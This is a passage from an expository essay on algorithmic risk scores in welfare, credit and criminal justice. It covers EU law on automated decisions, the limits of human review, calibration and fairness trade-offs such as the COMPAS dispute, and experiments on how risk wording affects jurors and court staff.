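In the earlier example of stopping a claimant's payments, wrongly stopping them had a weight of 9 and wrongly continuing them a weight of 1, which gave a cut-off of 90 per cent. If the system recommends stopping them, and the official expects a reprimand with a weight of 20 if she continues them and turns out to be wrong, her cut-off falls to 9 ÷ (9 + 1 + 20), or 30 per cent. If she has considered all the evidence, including the recommendation, and thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that the claimant is not entitled to the payments, she will now stop them. She understands the probability and knows that the claimant is probably entitled to the money, so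 showing her the number more clearly would not change her decision.

If the system had recommended that she keep paying, and she expected the same reprimand for wrongly stopping the money, her cut-off would rise to 29 ÷ 30, or about 97 per cent. She would then ignore fairly strong evidence of her own that something was wrong.

Officials in the model follow recommendations more often as the extra penalty for wrongly going against one grows. Their decisions get worse because they make less use of information that only they have. An official who is certain of the answer has no mistake to fear, so the harm is greatest in hard cases, where she is likely to be wrong whatever she decides and can avoid the extra penalty by following the recommendation. In some situations, officials make worse decisions with any recommendation than with none.

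McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the best recommendation may differ from the decision the algorithm would make by itself. If officials are too afraid to go against a recommendation of jail, the system should recommend jail less often. In their model, it is also better for the system to give a neutral "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. They point out that a plain risk score can have the same effect as an explicit recommendation if readers assume that a high number means they should act.

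The model shows what would happen if officials feared blame in this way, but it does not estimate how many do. It also assumes that the official otherwise shares the designer's priorities. Where officials are harsher than the law intends, as Kentucky legislators evidently thought, making it easier to be lenient could improve decisions. The designer's priorities then matter more, because they will influence thousands of decisions that appear to be made by individual judges.

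### When European law treats a score as a decision

Banks and credit agencies have a reason to insist that a score is only information. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

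SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. An applicant known in court as OQ was turned down by a lender and asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was low. The EU judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the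 law, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would have to explain a score it did not understand.

SCHUFA gave lenders a probability with no label or recommendation. The score became a decision in law because of how lenders used it, so an agency cannot escape Article 22 just by wording its output more modestly. The same number could be a decision at one bank and background information at another.

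The court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score. Counting how often decisions match the score is a poor test, because a careful lender might refuse the same people for its own reasons. A comparison like Albright's, between similar cases with and without the output, would be more informative, but few applicants could obtain one. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond credit. Stopping someone's welfare benefit because of a score clearly affects that person significantly, but an invitation to an interview may not have a significant enough effect for the ruling to apply.

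The same court dealt with explanations in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is similar to the reasons American lenders give borrowers they refuse. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy.

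Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewrite that would make automated decisions easier, as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among member states appeared to drop the rewrite, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until they reach a deal, the existing Article 22 and the two rulings on it still apply.

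The EU's AI Act of 2024 focuses on the person who reads the output. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover many of the systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, that lenders use to score individuals, and that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

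None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for such systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force a week earlier, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also weakens a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge.

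### Whether human review works

Both European laws rely heavily on a human reviewer. A company can keep a decision outside Article 22 by having a person make it, although Europe's data protection authorities have warned that a reviewer with no real influence does not count.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, thinks this reliance is a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world that require or encourage human oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice, and training or explanations do not reliably help. McLaughlin and Spiess summarise an earlier laboratory experiment by Green and Yiling Chen as showing that risk scores could make people too sensitive to risk, so that they gave too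 little weight to other things that mattered to the decision.

Green also argues that requiring human review can do harm. It reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust to work alone. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output, even if they had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake. The Dutch childcare scandal fits this description fairly well, since an official handled each case but could not see why the model had selected it.

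He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before using it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The AI Act requires less. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to measure how often they catch a wrong score.

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Screeners in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low, and the judge in the Wisconsin trial generally did better than if the recommendations had always been followed. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random.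 This supports Green's doubts about reviewers but complicates his wider position, because it could equally be used to argue for giving the algorithm more power.

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in an automated process can have roles besides catching errors, such as taking responsibility for the decision or treating the person affected with dignity. A claimant who wants to explain an unusual bank deposit needs someone to listen, however accurate that person's judgments are. Green could fairly answer that a listener with no time and no power to change the result would not help her much.

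Another difficulty with Green's proposal is that an agency must prove its staff can supervise a model, but not that they make good decisions without one, so it may keep relying on their unaided judgement even if that is worse. But a trial like the one in Larimer County can compare the two approaches, and an agency that could run one has little excuse for assuming that its reviewers will supervise the model well.

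Some reviews fail because officials find it harder to disagree with a recommendation than to follow it, and agencies can reduce that difference. Many agencies require a written reason or a supervisor's signature only when an official departs from the recommendation. If they instead checked a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the recommendation, an official who approved a bad recommendation without reading the file would have as much to explain as one who wrongly rejected a good one.

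## What a calibrated probability does and does not tell an institution

The cost rule in the last section works only if the official has a calibrated probability. Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s

Here Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, and the vertical bar means "among cases with". Real models meet this condition only approximately, and testers have to group similar scores because few people have exactly the same one.

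A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. The table compares three models on the same 100,000 claimants, 2,000 of whom receive the wrong amount.

| Model | Score | Claimants with that score | Share receiving the wrong amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100,000 | 2% |
| B | 22% | 6,300 | 22% |
| B | 0.6% | 93,700 | 0.6% |
| C | 90% | 6,300 | 22% |
| C | 40% | 93,700 | 0.6% |

Model A gives every claimant the base rate. It is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help an agency choose whom to check. Model C ranks claimants exactly as well as model B, but its probabilities are badly wrong.

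Statisticians call the ability to tell cases apart "discrimination", which here has nothing to do with unfair treatment. They often measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting a tie as half. Model A's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, while B's and C's are both 0.825. An agency buying a model therefore needs to see both measures.

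A cut-off can also miss nearly everyone who goes on to offend, even when the tool is well calibrated. In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026) tested FoVOx, a Swedish tool that estimates the chance that a patient leaving forensic psychiatric care will commit a violent crime that leads to a conviction. Among 767 patients discharged from 2014 to 2023, its calibration was generally good and its AUC at 12 months was 0.69. But few patients scored above 20 per cent, and a cut-off at that level would have caught only 2 per cent of those who offended in the first year. This does not mean the tool misjudged the rest, because a large group of people at low risk can produce more crimes than a small group at high risk.

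### One person, several scores

Two models can both give accurate rates for groups and still give the same person different probabilities. Suppose an agency has 4,000 claimants, with 1,000 in each of the four combinations below. The table shows the share of claimants in each combination who receive the wrong amount.

| | First-time applicant | Has claimed before | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 20% | 40% | 30% |
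| Employee | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| All | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Two risk models can be perfectly calibrated and equally accurate but give the same person different scores. Suppose one model uses only employment status and the other uses only claim history. A self-employed woman applying for the first time scores 30 per cent on the first and 10 per cent on the second. An agency that investigates everyone above 25 per cent would investigate her only if it used the first model. A model with both inputs would give her 20 per cent, and a third input might change the figure again.

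Models that perform about equally well can make conflicting predictions for the same person, even when they use the same inputs. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) named this problem predictive multiplicity. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) fitted two models to the same artificial data. The models had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89 and gave the same yes-or-no answers, but one gave a particular case a 9.3 per cent risk and the other 40.0 per cent. Neither model was well calibrated, so better-calibrated models might have disagreed less. But *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) also found conflicting predictions for the same patient among medical models whose overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

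Watson-Daniels and her co-authors suggest calculating a "viable prediction range" for each person, from the lowest to the highest estimate among all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. An official who saw "9 to 40 per cent" would know that the person's risk score depended heavily on which model the agency had picked.

Similarly accurate models can disagree about individuals less in practice than in theory. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases to build many models of similar accuracy, and found that the models agreed about individual prisoners far more often than in the theoretical worst case. But all the models were simple points systems, so a more varied set might have disagreed more.

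Where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any model assigns. This gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt, but an agency could not do the same with probabilities and keep them calibrated, because the lowest of several calibrated estimates will be too low on average.

### Differences between subgroups

A score can be right on average across a population but wrong for a large group within it. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, rates defendants from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 8 to 10 "high". *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, examined people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Within two years, 61.2 per cent of the men labelled "high" had reoffended, compared with 47.5 per cent of the women. Any single percentage for that label would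 have been too low for the men or too high for the women.

Checking calibration separately for men and women would still leave smaller groups unprotected. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying. The scores are calibrated for the community as a whole, but its creditworthy members cannot get loans.

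Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a long list, including overlapping groups such as women, people under 30 and women under 30. The basic method finds a group and a range of scores where the predictions don't match the outcomes, corrects them, and repeats until no listed group is off by more than a set margin. The list cannot include every possible group, because that would require predicting each person perfectly.

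Checking calibration within subgroups does find errors that checking only the whole population misses. In most of its tests, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found significantly greater miscalibration within subgroups than across the whole population. It is less clear whether the special methods for correcting these errors are worth using. Meta has put one into hundreds of its models, and *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat a standard calibration method in live tests of 24 out of 27 models. But *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark tests in which ordinary calibration gave better results within subgroups than setting aside some of the data for a separate correction.

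Public agencies also have far less data than Meta. Rotterdam's training data, for example, included too few people under 27 to check whether a score of 30 per cent was accurate for that age group.

### Old data and recorded outcomes

A model can lose its calibration without being changed. Suppose a simpler claim form cuts the base rate among the 100,000 claimants from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, while the model's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The share of flags that are correct falls from 22 per cent to 12 per cent, but the screen will still show 22 per cent until somebody checks the figure.

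FoVOx performed fairly well when Sivak and colleagues tested it on newer patients. Its AUC was 0.69 at 12 months and 0.71 at 24 months, down from 0.77 in the original cohort, which was more than a decade old and included people treated in prison. The tool somewhat overestimated the highest risks at 12 months and slightly underestimated risk at 24 months.

A model is also calibrated only for the recorded outcome. Tools that predict "recidivism" do not all predict the same outcome. COMPAS's makers describe theirs as a new offence within two years, which ProPublica measured by arrests. RisCanvi predicts a return to prison under a new sentence within five years, which is hard to record because some people return for a crime they committed before their first term.

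Arrests depend on what the police do as well as on what the person does. Suppose 40 of every 100 people released in each of two districts reoffend, and the police catch half of them in one district and a quarter in the other. A model calibrated for arrest would give people in the first district a 20 per cent risk and people in the second a 10 per cent risk, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. The scores would be correct for arrest, but a judge who read them as the chance of reoffending would underestimate that chance in both districts and see a difference that did not exist. The assumed catch rates are realistic, since FBI figures cited in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) show that the police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015.

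Similar problems affect welfare and child protection. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months studying a child welfare agency in the American Midwest. Their paper, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), argues that public agencies define outcomes such as need poorly and inconsistently. Even a clearly defined outcome, such as court-ordered removals in Allegheny County, can depend on officials' decisions.

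### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 40 per cent chance of reoffending, and the probation service responds to their scores with close supervision that halves the risk. Then 200 reoffend instead of 400. The model now looks badly calibrated, and a new model trained on these results would give similar people 20 per cent. If the service stopped supervising them because of the lower scores, the rate would go back to 40 per cent.

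Acting on a risk score can also make the predicted outcome more likely. A lender that charges more interest to borrowers with high risk scores makes their loans harder to repay, so some of them default because of the score. The model then looks accurate, even though the lender helped cause the defaults.

A probability always depends on an assumption about what the institution will do. For the same person at the same time, a 40 per cent risk without supervision and a 20 per cent risk with it can both be correct. An official deciding whether to supervise that person needs the first figure, while one deciding whether existing supervision is enough needs the second.

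### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS started a long argument about whether the tool was biased against Black defendants. The table uses ProPublica's counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. ProPublica treated any score above "low" as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants: rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk: rearrested | 63% | 59% |
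| Not rearrested: labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Rearrested: labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the COMPAS risk tool labelled Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed that the scores were approximately calibrated for both.

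Both sides' figures were correct, which was possible because the two groups had different base rates of rearrest. A hypothetical tool flags 60 per cent of the people who will be rearrested in each of two groups of 1,000, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group will be rearrested. In a group with a base rate of 51 per cent, it correctly flags 306 people and wrongly flags 204, or 42 per cent of the 490 who will not be rearrested. In a group with a base rate of 39 per cent, it correctly flags 234 people and wrongly flags 156, or 26 per cent of the 610 who will not be.

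Chouldechova gives the general formula:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. FPR is the share of people without the outcome who get a flag, and FNR is the share of people with the outcome who do not get one. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPR must also differ.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, with no cut-off. Let x be the average score of people who are not rearrested and y the average score of those who are. In a calibrated group the average of all scores equals the base rate, so

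(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Institutions may want a risk score to meet three conditions across two groups: it is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. If the groups have different base rates, a score can meet all three only by predicting perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model cannot come close to meeting all three unless its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

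Unequal error rates do not prove that a model treats a group unfairly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20 per cent in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the forecast gave too high a chance of rain on the two dry days, but nobody could have told in advance which days those would be.

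The comparison with rain forecasts is less reassuring when the outcome is arrest, because arrests depend partly on police decisions. If police arrest Black reoffenders more readily than white ones, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing, and a score calibrated for arrest will reproduce that part. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This affects how reliable the labels appear but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica objected to.

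An institution has to choose which kind of equality it wants. Chouldechova points out that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates harm people in the group with the higher base rate who would never have been rearrested. Equalising the share of defendants wrongly flagged in each group in Broward County, while keeping the label equally reliable across groups, would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were rearrested. Using a different cut-off for each group would avoid this, but the same label would then mean a different risk depending on the defendant's race.

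### When a correct probability misleads its reader

An official usually combines a score with her own impression of the case. Suppose a caseworker reviews 200 claims. The model gives 100 of them a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and the other 100 a 60 per cent chance. The table shows how many are actually wrong.

| | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker suspicious | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
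| Caseworker not suspicious | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated and a caseworker's suspicions are useful, claims that score 60 per cent can be less risky than claims that score 40 per cent, both among the claims she suspects and among those she doesn't. This could happen if she became suspicious of a clean-looking record only when she had seen something serious. Suppose an investigation is worthwhile only when the risk is above 75 per cent, and the suspicious claims that score 40 per cent are above that threshold while those that score 60 per cent are below it. She should then investigate the first group and leave the second, but an institution that treats a higher score as a stronger reason to act would not do this.

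*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that there are infinitely many situations like this. Its solution is to multicalibrate the model on the official's own confidence. She first records how confident she is, and the system then corrects the score for cases in which she had that level of confidence. In the example, it would display 80, 70, 30 or 20 per cent.

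They also looked at existing data on four tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and recognising cities in photographs. People did better with the AI's advice than without it on all four, but they beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, where the AI's confidence fitted best with their own. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the better fit explains the result.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) later tested the idea directly in an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw part of a pile of cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn from it, then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers skewed the cards that some participants saw so that their impressions matched the AI's probabilities more or less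 closely. When their first guess was the worse bet, participants in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up choosing the better one.

But those groups had seen different cards, so the display alone did not produce the gain. A fourth group, which played under the same conditions as the worst-aligned group but saw corrected probabilities, improved by only about 2 percentage points. That is a small benefit for an agency that would have to collect every official's opinion on thousands of cases.

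Officials also learn from the scores they see. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices practised with an AI and then made judgements without it. The AI was about 94 per cent accurate, and its probabilities were displayed in one of three ways. The paper concludes that the display best calibrated to the model is not necessarily the best one to learn from.

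Sometimes an institution needs less than full calibration. Decision calibration requires only that the probabilities correctly predict the average losses from the decisions they will inform. Suppose 100 claimants score 20 per cent and 30 of them receive the wrong amount, while another 100 score 60 per cent and 50 do. Both scores are off by ten points, but an agency that writes to everyone above 10 per cent and stops payments only above 90 per cent will treat all 200 people alike, and it will correctly expect 80 wrong payments among them. If another team later sets a cut-off at 55 per cent, it will act on the second group, whose real risk is only 50 per cent. A model that is good enough for one decision may therefore need checking again before an institution uses it for another.

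Even a perfect probability of a bad outcome does not show whether acting will help. Suppose one defendant has a 60 per cent chance of missing court, which a text reminder would reduce to 55, and another has a 30 per cent chance, which it would reduce to 10. The reminder reduces the second defendant's risk by four times as much, although the first has twice the risk. To choose between them, the court needs an estimate of how much the reminder would reduce each defendant's risk, preferably from a controlled trial.

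The inputs to a risk score cannot show how much an intervention would reduce risk. In Sivak and colleagues' updated version of FoVOx, patients taking the antipsychotic clozapine at discharge reoffended violently at about 0.3 times the rate of otherwise similar patients. This makes clozapine useful for prediction, but the patients who receive it may differ in ways the model does not measure, so the figure does not show that prescribing it more widely would prevent crime.

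### What to put beside the number

How people read percentages is a separate question, but the display can at least make clear what the number refers to. For a flagged claimant in the invented agency, it could contain the following:

| Item | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Payment is wrong, through fraud, an honest mistake or an official's error |
| Period | This month's payment |
| Comparison group | 22 in 100 flagged claimants, compared with 2 in 100 of all claimants |
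| Data source | Staff checks of randomly chosen claims, flagged and unflagged |
| Last check | March 2026, including results by age and sex |

For a forecast, the outcome line should also state what the institution is assumed to do, as in "rearrest within two years if released without supervision".

The last two lines are the hardest to fill in honestly. An agency without a formal programme of random checks can still rank cases and choose which to look at first, but it has no sound basis for displaying a percentage. DWP has no such programme for advances.

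## Labels, percentages and ranges compared in experiments

An agency with a calibrated probability must still decide how to word it. Psychologists have tested the options by giving people the same case with the same risk worded in different ways. The wording often changed how dangerous a person seemed. It changed decisions less often, and in recent experiments with judges and other court staff it made almost no difference.

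### Jurors and the "high risk" label

The American federal government and 20 states can confine people who have served a sentence for a sexual offence if they are likely to commit another. Jurors usually make this decision, as *'He seems odd'* (2021) explains. They often hear about a score from the Static-99R, a ten-item checklist that covers a man's age, criminal record and victims.

Jorge Varela and colleagues gave 211 people who had been called for jury duty a description of an offender and his Static-99R result. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* sets out the six versions:

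| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Low" risk category | "High" risk category |
| Relative risk | Three-fourths of the typical sex offender's rate | 2.91 times the typical sex offender's rate |
| Rate | 9.4% rearrested for a sexual offence within five years | 31.2% rearrested for a sexual offence within five years |

Participants rated the high scorer as clearly more dangerous than the low scorer only when they read labels. They also rated a man with a score of 6 as about two-thirds of a standard deviation riskier when they read "high" than when they read "31.2 per cent".

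The label may have exaggerated the risk, but it made people respond to the score. People who read the rates instead gave almost the same ratings at 9.4 per cent as at 31.2 per cent, even though the second risk is more than three times as high.

Most participants had probably made up their minds about sex offenders beforehand. Across all six versions, 95 per cent expected the man to commit another sexual offence within five years. Of those who read that his rate was three-quarters of the typical offender's, almost 80 per cent still said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend. The "low" label did little to change this, and people who read it rated the result as less important than any other group did. A label may therefore make an alarming score more persuasive but do little to make a reassuring one more persuasive.

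Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, asked mock jurors for a verdict. They described four Static-99R risk levels with either verbal labels or numbers. Higher risk led to more votes for confinement, but only among jurors who read the labels. Even those jurors seem to have sorted the four levels into just "low" and "high". This is the best evidence that a label can change a lay decision, but it does not show that labels led to better decisions.

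Some jurors may understand a percentage and still vote to confine someone whose risk is fairly low. In Knighton, Murrie and colleagues' *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, 153 jurors answered a questionnaire after 14 real hearings, and 82 per cent of them counted a 15 per cent chance of reoffending as "likely". Under the cost rule described earlier, a juror who would confine a man at 15 per cent thinks that wrongly releasing him is almost six times as bad as wrongly confining him, and better wording would not change that opinion.

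### What a number adds to a juror's estimate

In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019) played a recording of an expert witness to 155 people who had served on criminal juries. The expert described a defendant's risk of violence in one of six ways. Some jurors heard only that the defendant was "medium risk", and some heard only what treatment and supervision he needed. Others heard a percentage, alone or combined with the other information.

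Jurors who heard no percentage gave the highest estimates of the offender's risk, well above the expert's own estimate. Among jurors who did hear a percentage, a bar chart and a medical example did not change the estimates. The format also made no difference to the sentence jurors chose or to how they felt about releasing the offender. According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, the seriousness of the crime may have hidden an effect of the format on both.

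Jurors also overestimated the risk when they had to predict violence over a period that the expert had not mentioned, and giving them a percentage did not reduce this error. This is another reason to state the period next to the number.

Hearing a percentage does not always bring people's estimates close to the expert's figure. In an earlier experiment with 103 former jurors, Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues again found that people who heard numbers gave the lowest estimates (*Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?*, 2019). But the groups' average estimates ranged from about 40 to 62 per cent, while the expert had put the risk at 17 per cent over seven years and 31 per cent over ten.

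A risk score can reduce the influence of irrelevant information. In *'He seems odd'*, 427 mock jurors read about an offender described either as a bank manager who played the church organ or as a janitor whose neighbour found him odd. They thought the janitor was more likely to reoffend, although none of these details predicts reoffending. After they read the offender's Static-99R result, which was the same in both versions, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers had expected the difference to persist, because earlier studies had found that jurors gave such scores little weight.

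### Clinicians and "20 out of every 100"

A percentage can also be written as a frequency, such as "22 in 100" instead of "22 per cent". Many people find frequencies easier to picture, which may be a disadvantage when the outcome is violent.

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess patients for courts and secure hospitals. Of those who read another expert's estimate that 20 out of every 100 patients like "Mr. Jones" would commit an act of violence, 41 per cent refused to discharge him. Of those who read that such patients had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, only 21 per cent refused. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, a later review by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, explains that the percentage made people think of one man who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while the frequency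 made them imagine the violent patients among the hundred.

Clinicians' own estimates were also lower when the response form offered more choices among small probabilities, and instruction in making such judgements did not remove the effect. A percentage in an expert's report may therefore depend partly on the form the expert filled in.

Presenting risk as a frequency instead of a percentage has not changed decisions very reliably. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, found that frequencies made decisions more cautious only among those who worked in forensic facilities. The same was true of vivid descriptions of the violence.

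Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias*, found no such difference among 246 people who work in pretrial courts. Participants read about a defendant whose risk was given as a percentage or a frequency, and as the chance of success or failure. Neither the format nor the framing affected whether they recommended release with or without conditions. If half of them saw each format, a 20-point gap like the one in the Mr. Jones experiment would probably have shown up, but a 10-point gap could easily have been missed.

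In the same experiment, participants were more likely to recommend conditions for high-risk defendants than for low-risk ones if the defendant was White, but not if he was Black. Zottola and colleagues concluded that courts should work on applying risk assessment results fairly, since changing how they were presented did not help.

Decisions can also depend on whether a risk is worded as the chance of failure or of success. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John in which participants were more likely to commit a person who was "26 percent likely to be violent" than one who was "74 percent likely to be nonviolent". An agency could show both figures. For a flagged claimant in the earlier example, the screen could show that 22 in 100 such payments are wrong and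 78 are right.

### Judges and probation officers

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission wanted to know how to show a new risk score to the people who would use it. Ruback and colleagues emailed a survey to nearly 1,000 judges, prosecutors, public defenders and probation staff, and 200 completed it. For each of six real cases, respondents read a summary and estimated the offender's chance of rearrest within three years. They then saw his risk score and the rearrest rate for people with that score, estimated the chance again and chose a sentence. Some saw only the total score, while others also saw how many points came from factors such as his age and record. The rates appeared in either a table or a bar graph.

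The practitioners changed 45 per cent of their estimates after seeing the score, but on average their estimates moved by only about four percentage points, mostly towards the actual rate. The amount of detail had no measurable effect. The choice between a table and a graph had an effect only in the two burglary cases, and the effects went in opposite directions. Participants clearly preferred the most detailed version with a graph, but this does not show that it helped them.

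Two of the offenders had the same score and therefore the same 26 per cent rearrest rate, which was highlighted on the screen:

| | Theft case | Drug case |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate for this score | 26% | 26% |
| Average estimate before seeing the score | 35% | 64% |
| Average estimate after seeing the score | 31% | 50% |
| Practitioners who chose prison | 28% | 29% |

The practitioners evidently did not treat the percentage as a verdict. They may have had good reasons to depart from it, since the case summaries contained facts the score left out. But they were slow to give up their first impression of the drug offender.

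Labels leave even more room for interpretation. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, gave 309 juvenile court staff a description of a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The description labelled him low, moderate, high or very high risk, with no percentage. About four in five of the staff were probation officers, and most of the rest were judges or magistrates.

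On average, participants estimated a 17 per cent chance that the "low" risk boy would commit another crime within a year, 37 per cent for "moderate" and 51 per cent for "high". Individual estimates varied widely, from 0 to 50 per cent for "low" and from 0 to about 90 per cent for "high" and "very high" together. One officer could therefore take "low" to mean a greater risk than another officer took "high" to mean.

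The label had no significant direct effect on how likely participants said they were to send the boy to a residential facility after he tested positive for marijuana. Their own estimates of his chance of committing another crime were slightly more closely related to that decision. For each extra 10 points in the estimate, the stated likelihood of placement was about 2 points higher. The estimate may not have caused the decision, because someone who already wanted to place the boy might have given a higher estimate.

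McPhee and colleagues excluded another 221 people who failed questions about basic facts in the description, including 123 who failed the one about his risk level. Officials who skim a real file may miss the label too.

### Whether a range is better than one number

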